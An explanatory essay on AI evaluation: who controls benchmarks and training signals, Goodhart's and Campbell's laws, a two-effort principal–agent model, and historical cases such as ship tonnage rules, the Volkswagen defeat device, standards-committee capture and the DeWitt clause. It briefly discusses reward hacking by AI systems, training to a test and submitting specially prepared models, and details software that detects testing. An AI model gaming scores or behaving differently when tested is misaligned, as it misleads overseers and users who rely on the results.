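# Who defines "good" in AI evaluation: control over the metrics and training signals that shape AI systems

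## How control of a measure becomes control of behaviour

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems and turning the results into scores. Companies that build the systems use the scores to decide which version to develop further, customers use them to compare products, and some governments have begun to require testing by law. Because so many people act on the scores, developers have a reason to change their systems to raise them. The people who set a test therefore have some influence over what gets built, even if they don't own a model or give anyone instructions.

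### A coding test and its parts

Suppose a university group wants to know which AI systems are good at programming. It collects 500 fault reports from real software projects, gives each system every report with the faulty code, and asks for a repair. A program runs a set of checks on the repaired code. The metric is the rule that turns performance into a number, here the percentage of repairs that pass every check. The 500 tasks and the metric together make up a benchmark. A published ranking of systems by that percentage is a leaderboard.

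A developer, the company or group that trains a system, can also use the result of the check in training. The system receives a reward for each repair that passes, and training adjusts the system so that its repairs pass more often. The result is then a training signal, a number or comparison that training pushes the system to improve. Some systems may have memorised the answers, so the university group might keep back another 100 tasks, called a held-out set, that no developer ever sees.

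Even so, the percentage may be a poor measure of programming ability, because a repair can pass every check and still be code that no colleague could read. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the quality a tester wants to measure from the task chosen to represent it and the metric chosen to score that task. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the quality is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

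### Four decisions, three routes

Whoever controls a measure decides what to measure, how to score it, who gets access, and when to change or retire the measure. The university group made the first decision when it collected fault repairs and left out designing a new program or explaining old code to a beginner. Scoring covers both the metric and the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes the test. A system allowed ten attempts will usually beat the same system allowed one. Access includes seeing the tasks in advance, entering a system for the ranking and inspecting the raw results. Decisions to change or retire a measure matter because removing faulty tasks can change a ranking, and because a developer that leads an old test has little reason to welcome a new one. One organisation may make all four decisions, or several may share them.

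A score changes a system in three ways. Buyers and investors use it to decide what to buy or fund, developers train systems to optimise it, and laws make market access depend on it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes similar feedback through the market, development and regulation.

The market route exists because most customers cannot check for themselves how well a system reasons or writes code. Dave and colleagues compare AI capability to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer has to take largely on trust. Customers rely on published scores instead, so the scores influence sales, and investors watch both. It is uncertain how strongly this affects investment. Dave and colleagues call the effect plausible but do not claim to have measured it.

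Training can use a score directly, as in the coding example, where the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. The reward can also come from a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgements to score answers. A developer who knows roughly what a test's tasks look like can train for it indirectly, without access to the test, by choosing similar training examples. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a widespread assumption that developers do this for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, with an effect close to memorisation. The paper offers no proof, and outsiders who cannot see the training data would struggle to find any.

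For the legal route, Branford and Kraft point to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for systems it classes as high-risk. Once those requirements apply, a system that fails them cannot legally be sold. Dave and colleagues add that the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. A developer cannot ignore a legal threshold the way a buyer can ignore a bad score when the price is right, so whoever sets the protocol has more power over developers than someone whose scores only inform buyers.

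### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Long before language models existed, economists and social scientists had noticed that a measure can become less reliable when it is used as a target. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that July that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year.

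In an encyclopaedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version comes from Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. It also leaves out his point that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may go easy on the people they regulate even when they can see the manipulation.

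Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who was studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law concerns the information an indicator loses, and Campbell's law adds the damage to the process being measured. One of his cases was a schools programme in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to how far their pupils' test scores rose. An outside evaluator revealed that the contractors had taught the answers to items on the final test. The contractors argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal, and the wording of their contracts gave this defence some support.

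Both laws allow for useful measures. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators so long as teachers aimed at general competence. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that optimizing a metric can improve a system up to a point, after which further effort is useless or harmful. If a coding test catches the faults that users care about, a developer who tries to raise the score is also working in users' interests. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and they note that researchers who sorted models' errors on it could guide improvements in later models. But they also think that leaked test items probably account for part of the rise in scores.

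### A model with two kinds of effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave economists the standard way to reason about how measures shape behaviour. In their model of pay, an employee has several tasks, the employer can measure some better than others, and the employee responds to whatever the employer rewards. A simplified version applies to a developer and a benchmark.

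Let the developer divide its work between e₁, effort on code that passes automatic checks, and e₂, effort on code that people can read and maintain. The benchmark gives these weights w₁ and w₂, so the published score is w₁e₁ + w₂e₂. Each point of score is worth b to the developer in sales, investment or permission to sell. Effort has a rising cost, equal to half of its square. The developer therefore maximises

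b(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂) − ½(e₁² + e₂²).

An extra unit of e₁ adds bw₁ to the developer's reward and e₁ to its costs, so the developer increases e₁ until the two are equal, at e₁ = bw₁. Likewise, e₂ = bw₂. Each effort equals the strength of the reward times the weight the scorer chose for it.

Suppose b is 10 and users care mostly about readable code, giving readability a weight of 0.7 and automatic checks a weight of 0.3. The table compares a benchmark that gives almost all its weight to automatic checks with one that uses the users' weights.

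| Scoring weights (checks, readability) | Efforts (e₁, e₂) | Published score | Value to users | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 9, 1 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 41 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 3, 7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 29 |

The product changed without any order from the scorer. The narrow test also produces the higher published score, 8.2 against 5.8, even though users get less and the developer spends more. Someone reading only the leaderboard would think the worse product was better.

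The three routes set b and the scorer sets the weights, so a badly weighted test is harmless if nobody acts on it but may do harm once a legal threshold is attached. A test that scored readability alone would give users more than one that copied their weights. It would lead to efforts of 0 and 10 and a user value of 7, but at a cost of 50. Copying the users' weights gives the best result once cost is subtracted from the benefit, provided that a unit of user value is worth 10, the same as a point of score.

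In practice, the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers, which the simple version ignores. Adding a small penalty of 0.1 × e₁ × e₂ for that competition cuts effort on readability under the narrow test from 1 to about 0.1. Such competition is the basis for Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known conclusion, that an employer may do well to pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) relates their example of a teacher whose bonus for test results takes hours away from creative problem-solving, which the school also wants but cannot easily measure. A flat salary may therefore serve the pupils better. The paper applies the lesson to AI, where training hard on what designers can measure may degrade qualities they cannot measure.

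Later work has applied the model to AI development. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), the AI system being trained takes the employee's place and shifts its effort towards whatever earns reward. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) studies people in machine-learning contests, using code from the contest platform Kaggle. Contestants split their time between creative work and mechanical tuning, which raises the visible score and which AI tools have made easy. This case is harsher than Holmstrom and Milgrom's because only the creative work benefits the organiser.

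Dave and colleagues extend the idea to a simulated market in which six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, several kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers react to one another. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, and too little to communication early in a run and to safety later on. They built in this mismatch, so the resulting gap between scores and satisfaction is not evidence about real companies, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Hiding a benchmark's tasks and weights narrowed the gap for most benchmarks but widened it for a few, depending on which skills gained credit under the hidden weights. A held-out test set guards against memorised answers but cannot correct a benchmark that rewards the wrong skills.

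### When nobody has agreed what the test is for

In the model the scorer at least knows what the two efforts are. Bean and colleagues set out to see how often that holds for real benchmarks. They started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 specialists went through the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure. Among the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term had many possible meanings or no clear one; "harmlessness" is one of the reviewers' examples. Taken together, these figures leave about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that is widely agreed. (Elsewhere the paper applies the 47.8% to all benchmarks, so the share is approximate.)

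Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten relied on complete real-world tasks. Only 46 of the papers had two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate, and the review's search missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are commercially important. A missing definition does not prove that a test is bad, but it lets the author, or whoever quotes the score, decide what the number stands for.

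In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight with technical problems. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning mostly agree, though reasoning benchmarks agree with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Benchmarks for safety labels such as bias and refusal often agree only weakly. Scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did, which suggests that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than what it is said to measure. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement may arise because the quality being measured has many sides, rather than because a benchmark is badly made.

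BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is a clear example. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the passage doesn't say. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a developer could improve its published record on bias by building a model that reasons better but is no less prejudiced.

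## Ships, car engines and emissions tests: machines built to suit a formula

In the two-effort model, producers shift their work towards whatever the formula counts. Three measures from outside AI can be used to check that prediction, because their formulas were public and the machines built under them were easy to examine.

### Ships rated without their depth

In Britain around 1800, a merchant ship's tonnage determined much of what its owner paid. Ports charged dues by the ton, and builders sold ships by the ton. Lloyd's, which classified ships for insurers, used the same number to set the size of a ship's anchors, cables and boats. Owners therefore wanted ships with a large hold and a low rated tonnage.

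In 1773 Parliament applied one rule, later called Builder's Old Measurement, to nearly all merchant ships. It used the length L and the greatest width B, known as the beam, both in feet:

tonnage = (L − 3/5 B) × B × B/2 ÷ 94.

The tonnage formula uses half the beam in place of depth. In his 1853 treatise *A review of the British Laws for the Admeasurement of the Tonnage*, the customs official Moorsom explains that this once worked because hulls were about half as deep as they were wide. An earlier version of the rule gave the sloop *Ann* 30.8 tons, and she usually carried 31 tons of stone.

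For a hull 100 feet long with a beam of 30 feet, the rule gives 82 × 30 × 15 ÷ 94, or about 393 tons. Cutting the beam to 25 feet gives 85 × 25 × 12.5 ÷ 94, or about 283 tons, which is 28% less. If the hold is roughly a box, the narrower ship loses a sixth of its cargo space, but the builder can restore it by making the hold 20% deeper, say 18 feet instead of 15. The owner then pays dues on 110 fewer tons for the same cargo space.

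Moorsom reported that the depth of many ships rose to more than three-quarters of the beam. His main example, the *Free Trader*, was 25.2 feet deep and 31.75 feet wide. The rule put her at 557 tons, but she carried between 850 and 900. *Tonnage*, in the 1860 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, cites parliamentary returns showing that the whole merchant fleet could carry a third more weight than its registered tonnage.

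The two accounts disagree about the shape of ships built under the old rule. Britannica describes them as "exceedingly narrow and deep in proportion to the length", while Moorsom thought the rule made them deep, short and full-bodied. They disagree because they hold different things fixed. If depth stays the same, extra beam raises the tonnage faster than it raises the space in the hold, so a narrow ship pays less for its capacity. Moorsom let depth grow along with beam. In his example of a 40-foot vessel, widening the beam from 10 feet to 11.4 raised the tonnage by 27% and the capacity by 30%, so the broader ship was slightly cheaper for its capacity. The old hulls were narrow for their depth but not for their length, and Britannica's own averages fit Moorsom better: ships under the old rule were about 3½ times as long as they were wide, and ships built after 1854 about five times.

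Before 1786, owners could cut their dues more easily by understating a ship's tonnage than by changing its design. French (1973), in *Eighteenth-Century Shipping Tonnage Measurements*, found that the tonnage on a ship's registration certificate was an estimate, roughly two-thirds of the figure that builders and buyers calculated with a formula. *Ship Crowding and Slave Mortality* describes many owners as systematically understating their tonnage. An Act of 1786 made the formula compulsory for registration, which gave these owners more reason to order hulls that measured low under it.

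It is harder to establish whether people drowned because of these hulls. According to Britannica, they were too unstable to carry the sail they needed to get away from a coast when the wind was blowing them towards it. Marine Review (1920) adds that they were liable to capsize. Lifeboat Magazine's *Tonnage Admeasurement. Report of the Royal Commission on Tonnage* reprints the magazine's 1855 claim that there had perhaps been "no more fruitful cause of shipwreck" than the old systems of measurement. The Royal Commission, reporting in the early 1880s, said more cautiously that the old law had made ships abnormally deep and that these were a very bad type of ship, "if not actually made dangerous thereby".

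Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar (2019), in *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution*, counted losses reported in the shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List* and compared them with insurance premiums. Losses on ocean routes almost halved between the 1780s and the 1820s, while the old rule was in force. They credit copper sheathing, iron fastenings and better charts. So the rule did not make ocean shipping steadily more dangerous, though losses might have fallen further under a better one. The study compares routes and decades but not hull shapes, and it leaves out the coastal trade, where *Lloyd's List* missed many wrecks.

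The complaint that British merchant ships sailed badly raises a similar difficulty. *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2017) found that East India Company and naval ships became nearly a third faster in moderate to strong winds. Ordinary merchant ships on the North Atlantic stayed well behind the best available technology, which the paper attributes to owners keeping costs low in a competitive trade. Tonnage dues were one of those costs, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the others. *Engineering Analysis of 19th Century British Merchant Ships and Shipbuilding* (Cannon, 2019) notes that most earlier work on the design of these ships was qualitative.

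Official commissioners said they were dissatisfied with the rule in 1821, but Parliament kept it for another fifteen years. The commissioners would have preferred to measure how much deeper a ship sat when loaded, but thought it impossible to fix the two waterlines reliably. Coal boats on the Tyne had been measured in much this way since 1694. Officials loaded each boat with a known weight of lead or iron and nailed marks to the hull at the waterline. Moorsom noted that this method gave no reason to prefer one hull shape over another, and that many of the boats sailed remarkably well.

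A new rule in 1836 used a ship's depth at three places and its breadth at several heights. Builders could still gain by shaping the hull around the measuring points, though the results were much less harmful, according to Britannica. The 1854 rule grew out of a commission on which Moorsom served as secretary. It estimated the enclosed volume from cross-sections measured along the whole length of the ship, and counted one ton for every 100 cubic feet. Ships became longer and shallower, although iron and steam were also changing their design in those years. The rule did not count space on the open deck, and in 1873 a Royal Commission called it "a direct inducement to carry cargo on the open deck".

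### Engines taxed by the width of their cylinders

The Royal Automobile Club, a British motorists' organisation, devised a horsepower rating for cars around 1910 at the government's invitation. From 1921, owners paid an annual tax of £1 for each unit of rated horsepower. The formula was

rated horsepower = D² × n ÷ 2.5,

where D is the bore, or inside diameter of a cylinder, in inches, and n is the number of cylinders. It ignored the stroke, which is the distance the piston travels along the cylinder.

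The rating left out the stroke because, at a fixed piston speed, a longer stroke means fewer turns of the engine and doesn't change the power. In a four-stroke engine, burning fuel pushes each piston on only one stroke in four, so a piston moving at 1,000 feet a minute is pushed for 250 of those feet. If the effective pressure is 67 pounds per square inch and the piston is D inches across, each cylinder does 67 × 0.785D² × 250 foot-pounds of work a minute. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so this comes to almost exactly D² ÷ 2.5 horsepower. Early in the century the rating was reasonably close to real power, but as engines improved, real output rose to as much as ten times the rating.

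A designer could then add power without adding tax by running the engine faster or lengthening the stroke. An eight-cylinder Daimler engine introduced in 1934 had a bore of 72 mm and a stroke of 115 mm. It was rated at 25.7 horsepower, but Daimler claimed it produced 90. An engine of the same 3.7-litre capacity with equal bore and stroke would have needed cylinders about 84 mm wide and would have been rated at about 35. At £1 per rated horsepower, the long, narrow cylinders saved the owner around £9 a year in tax. But a narrow cylinder leaves less room for valves, and a long stroke limits how fast an engine can safely turn.

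Historians disagree about how much the tax changed British cars. Some argue that it left manufacturers with small, slow-turning engines that suited few export markets. Others think it had less effect, because British buyers had modest incomes and expensive petrol and would have wanted small cars anyway, and because long strokes were common in early engines elsewhere too. Britain replaced the formula with a tax on engine capacity for new cars in 1947 and moved to a flat rate the following year, but the smallest version of the British Motor Corporation's B-series engine, in production from 1954, still had a bore of 65.5 mm and a stroke of 89 mm. This doesn't settle the question, because its designers may have preferred long strokes for other reasons or may have kept habits and machinery from the years of the tax.

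Carmakers kept using the rating to sell cars after the tax ended. They had named models after their tax class, and Standard and Lanchester were both still selling a "Ten" in the 1950s.

### Cars tested in a laboratory

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the European Union, it needs an official figure for carbon dioxide emissions. Until 2017 this came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which the car followed a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. EU emissions targets applied to the test result. Acceleration was gentle and the air conditioning stayed off, so the figure was always likely to be lower than a driver would get on the road.

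The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has for years tracked the difference between cars' official and real-world fuel consumption, using sources such as fuel records that drivers enter online. *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) reported that the difference had grown from roughly 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015. A constant difference would still have let buyers compare cars and regulators follow progress. The 2018 update, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, found that the difference had stabilised at 39% in 2017.

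Official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding the measured gap to each figure gives road emissions of roughly 185 and 165 grams, a drop of about 11%, so most of the improvement that regulators had asked for appeared only in laboratory tests.

Much of this was legal. A system that switches the engine off when the car is standing still saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway. Manufacturers could also choose favourable test conditions within the procedure's tolerances. In ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017), Uwe Tietge pointed out that the gap had grown much less in the United States, where independent testing of cars already on the road was standard practice. The American procedure also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of independent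 testing.

In September 2017, the EU began replacing the test with WLTP, a procedure closer to ordinary driving. The ICCT expected this to cut the gap roughly in half. Peter Mock of the ICCT, quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), warned that the new test had its own loopholes and that the gap could grow again. It did grow again. ICCT (2024) put it at 14.1% in 2022 for combustion and hybrid cars registered in Germany, which is still far below the old level.

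Plug-in hybrids, which run on either a charged battery or petrol, have a much larger gap. According to ICCT's *On the Way to ‘Real-World’ CO2 Values*, their average emissions on the road in 2023 were about five times the official figure, mainly because the official calculation assumed that people do more of their driving on battery power than they actually do. Parliament had made the same kind of error when it used an assumed depth for a ship, half its beam, instead of a measured one.

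### The Volkswagen software

The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides, air pollutants with their own legal limits, and involved much more than a favourable test. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the ICCT used on-board equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the standard allowed, although both models had passed the laboratory test.

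The explanation was in the cars' software. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to the agency's account, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers follows a published speed pattern and hardly needs steering, so these readings together identified the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced their effectiveness in normal driving. On the road, emissions reached up to 40 times the standard. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law, which prohibits it. By the time of the notice, Volkswagen had admitted installing it in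 nearly half a million cars (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*).

Road testing made this kind of software much harder to rely on, because a car on an ordinary road produces none of the signals that identify a laboratory. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that the EPA had told manufacturers it would add evaluations designed to look for defeat devices. By 2017 the EU had a limit for air pollutants measured on the road but no equivalent for carbon dioxide, and Mock was asking for one.

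### Adaptation and deception

The *Free Trader*'s length and beam and the 72 mm width of the Daimler's cylinders stayed the same whether or not anyone was measuring them. In both cases the owner gave the authorities true information and benefited from a bad formula. An owner who reported only two-thirds of his ship's tonnage gave them a false number, while Volkswagen gave them a true reading from a car that behaved differently once the test was over.

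Honest adaptation can do more damage than fraud. A fleet of unstable ships may be worse for sailors than a false entry in a register, and the lawful part of the carbon dioxide gap cancelled years of intended progress. The two problems need different remedies. Parliament could deal with deep hulls by changing the formula to measure depth, but even an honest, well-paid inspector could not have dealt with them under the old one. Better weights would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars detected the test and could have passed a stricter one the same way. Catching the company took an outsider with access to the cars in normal use.

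Some conduct falls between the two. A manufacturer that prepares an unusually light car for the laboratory may be within the rules, but it knows no customer will drive that car. AI developers face the same range of choices. A developer that trains its model on tasks resembling a benchmark is adapting to the formula, even if users gain little. Submitting a specially prepared version for testing and selling another is more like preparing the light car, and whether that counts as deception depends on what the developer tells the people who read the score.

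## Standards committees, software vendors and rating agencies: early fights over who writes the test

The shipowners and carmakers in the previous section worked within the existing formula. Other companies have tried to influence the test itself. Some sat on the committee that wrote it, while others controlled who could publish the results or paid for the grade.

### A letter about boiler safety

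If the water in a heating boiler runs low, the boiler can overheat or explode, so boilers carry a device that cuts off the fuel. For decades the American company McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these cutoffs. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a different kind, a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Boiling water surges, so the level at the probe can dip briefly even when there is plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay so that these dips would not cut off the fuel.

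The safety rule for cutoffs came from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit professional society. Its boiler code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded after a customer, a Brooklyn gas company, switched to Hydrolevel in early 1971. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and agreed to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin worded the letter to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as was routine, and he wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial" to avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee,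 and an ASME employee signed it without checking.

Hardin was an executive at an insurance company and did not work for McDonnell & Miller, which the insurer's controlling shareholder bought within the year.

His reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a time delay. The appeals court pointed out that the code required the fuel to stop by the time the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. If the level can fall half an inch during the delay, a probe mounted an inch above that point meets the requirement. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, the full committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but confirmed the "intent" of the first reply and added a warning James had suggested. Customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold everything except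 its lawsuit for salvage value.

ASME argued that it should not be liable for a scheme it had neither approved nor stood to gain from. Six of the nine justices ruled against it, and five of them agreed that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by people who act with its apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they speak for it. The majority reasoned that if liability depended on approval, a society would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about this code alone. One fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of more than $7 million, which the appeals court sent back for recalculation. The two companies that benefited had settled for a total of $800,000.

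ASME began publishing its written interpretations of the code, and the extra scrutiny turned up a few that needed correcting. The case also brought out a 1973 memo in which a McDonnell & Miller executive wrote that James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" for the company's products had helped it win more than 70% of the market. The executive was recommending that the company keep James, so he may have exaggerated, but the memo still describes the committee work as a planned strategy.

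Banning industry experts from committees would remove many of the people who understand the products. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends their participation as ethical and valuable if the committee is balanced and members disclose their interests. The problem in the Hydrolevel case was a procedure that let one man answer his own question on ASME's behalf. Company employees also help draft the technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

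### The 230 new members

The steel companies in the next case needed a majority vote in a large association. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code every three years, and most American states adopt it as law, many word for word. In 1980 the NFPA considered whether to approve plastic tubing for carrying electrical wires through walls and floors. An expert panel recommended approval, and the proposal then went to a members' meeting, where anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote.

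Allied Tube & Conduit was the country's largest maker of steel conduit, which the plastic tubing would compete with. Calkins (1988) relates in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment* that Allied and other steel interests recruited and paid for 230 new members, many of whom knew little about the subject. The steel interests ran the meeting like a political convention, with walkie-talkies, and won by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, the plastic tubing would have won by 390 votes to 164. At the US Supreme Court oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer said that its recruits included sales agents and the wife of a sales director.

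None of this broke the NFPA's rules. Justice Scalia remarked at oral argument that someone who packed a meeting in Congress or the Iowa caucuses would be called clever. Since a 1961 case about railroads and truckers, American antitrust law has protected companies that lobby together for legislation, even when their publicity is deceitful. Allied claimed this protection, arguing that states adopted the electrical code so readily that lobbying the NFPA amounted to lobbying the states.

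The Supreme Court rejected the argument, with two justices dissenting. It held that a company with a financial interest loses the protection for lobbying when it exercises decision-making power over a product standard inside a private association of market participants. The company can then be liable for harm that the standard does directly in the market. Allied owed $3.8 million, before the tripling that antitrust law requires, for sales the plastic tubing lost because the code left it out. The award did not cover sales lost because governments had made the code law, since the protection still applied to those losses.

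Companies can still argue their case. The plastic manufacturer's lawyer conceded that the steel companies could have jointly published a pamphlet of accurate data about the dangers of plastic. He thought they could probably also have lawfully telephoned existing members and urged them to attend. In dissent, Justice White complained that the majority's decision rested on the "context and nature" of the conduct and set no workable boundary. He feared its effect on the more than 400 private organisations that publish model codes.

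The steel companies may also have had a valid safety concern. The lower courts accepted that there was scientific evidence that the tubing was hazardous in a fire, and when the NFPA approved it in 1984, it limited its use to buildings of up to three storeys. But the expert panel had recommended approval, and so had 70% of the voters whom the steel companies had not recruited.

### An empty vacuum cleaner

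A company can lose sales if the conditions of an official test happen to suit its competitors. From September 2014, every vacuum cleaner sold in the European Union had to carry a label showing its energy efficiency and cleaning performance. Under the European Commission's rules, laboratories tested the machines with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson sells bagless vacuum cleaners, which separate dust from air by spinning it. The company argued that dust clogs the pores of a bag as it fills, so a bagged cleaner performs worse in the home than in the test. Dyson therefore thought the empty test put its machines at a disadvantage, according to the legal blog The IPKat (2018).

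The one real advantage of an empty receptacle is that laboratories can reproduce it exactly. Dyson lost its first case on this ground. *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (General Court of the European Union, 2015) records that the company had not shown that a more reliable, accurate and reproducible test existed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set that ruling aside in May 2017 and sent the case back.

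The second ruling, in November 2018, concerned the limits of the Commission's power. The Commission had written the test under a directive from the EU's legislators, which required the label to inform buyers about energy consumption during use. *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) reports the court's conclusion that testing with an empty receptacle did not reflect conditions "as close as possible to actual conditions of use". The Commission had disregarded an essential element of the directive, which it had no power to do, even to make laboratory testing more convenient. The court annulled the whole regulation because the test could not be separated from the rest, as ProductIP's *Vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately* explains, and energy labels for vacuum cleaners had to stop until the Commission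 wrote new rules.

Dyson won on narrow grounds. According to passages of the judgment quoted by Courthouse News, the court considered testing with an empty receptacle sufficient reason to annul the regulation, so it did not have to decide whether bagged cleaners were worse or whether the label discriminated against Dyson. By then the labels had been in shops for four years. Dyson claimed they had reduced its sales and raised its research costs, but in 2021 the General Court refused it compensation.

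### Licences that ban publication

Database companies found a simpler way to deal with an unwelcome test. In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing an experimental database machine and wanted to compare it with other systems. DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that no standard database benchmark existed at the time. He and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote one, ran it on several products and published the results with the products' names. Oracle's product did unusually badly.

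Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, was displeased. Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* repeats, as hearsay, a story that Ellison tried to get DeWitt dismissed. Oracle responded by adding a licence term that barred customers from publishing benchmark results for its software, and other companies copied this "DeWitt clause". Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) describes the clause as standard in most database vendors' licences and a main reason so many published comparisons don't name the systems they compare.

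The clause concerns access, one of the four decisions. Oracle could decide who was allowed to disclose benchmark results, so it didn't need to change DeWitt's queries or how he timed them. A company with this power can allow only flattering results to be published, so even accurate figures may mislead a buyer. It is hard to say how much the clause changed the databases themselves, because the licences prohibit the comparisons needed to find out.

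Amazon's cloud business responded with its own contract term. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes the provision, under which customers agree that Amazon may benchmark their products and publish the results, whatever the products' licences say. The blog's author, who is not a lawyer, wonders whether this lets Amazon get round competitors' bans. Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021. In *Transparency in benchmarking*, Dicken acknowledges that his company, PlanetScale, used to have one, and writes that many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons.

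### Vendors write their own benchmarks

The licences stopped outsiders from publishing results, but vendors went on advertising their own. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and a group of colleagues published a benchmark called DebitCredit, which simulated customers making deposits and withdrawals at a large bank. Vendors soon ran cut-down versions. Some left out the network of terminals that made the original demanding, then advertised the higher speeds. Customers could not compare the figures, and vendors who ran the full test looked worse than those who didn't.

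In August 1988, at the urging of the industry analyst Omri Serlin, eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to write common rules. A company that publishes a TPC result must also publish a full report of the hardware, software and settings, detailed enough for others to repeat the test. The company must also give the price of the whole system, which makes it harder to win with a machine too expensive for most buyers. The TPC later began requiring an independent auditor to check results on its main benchmarks before publication, and competitors can challenge a result afterwards.

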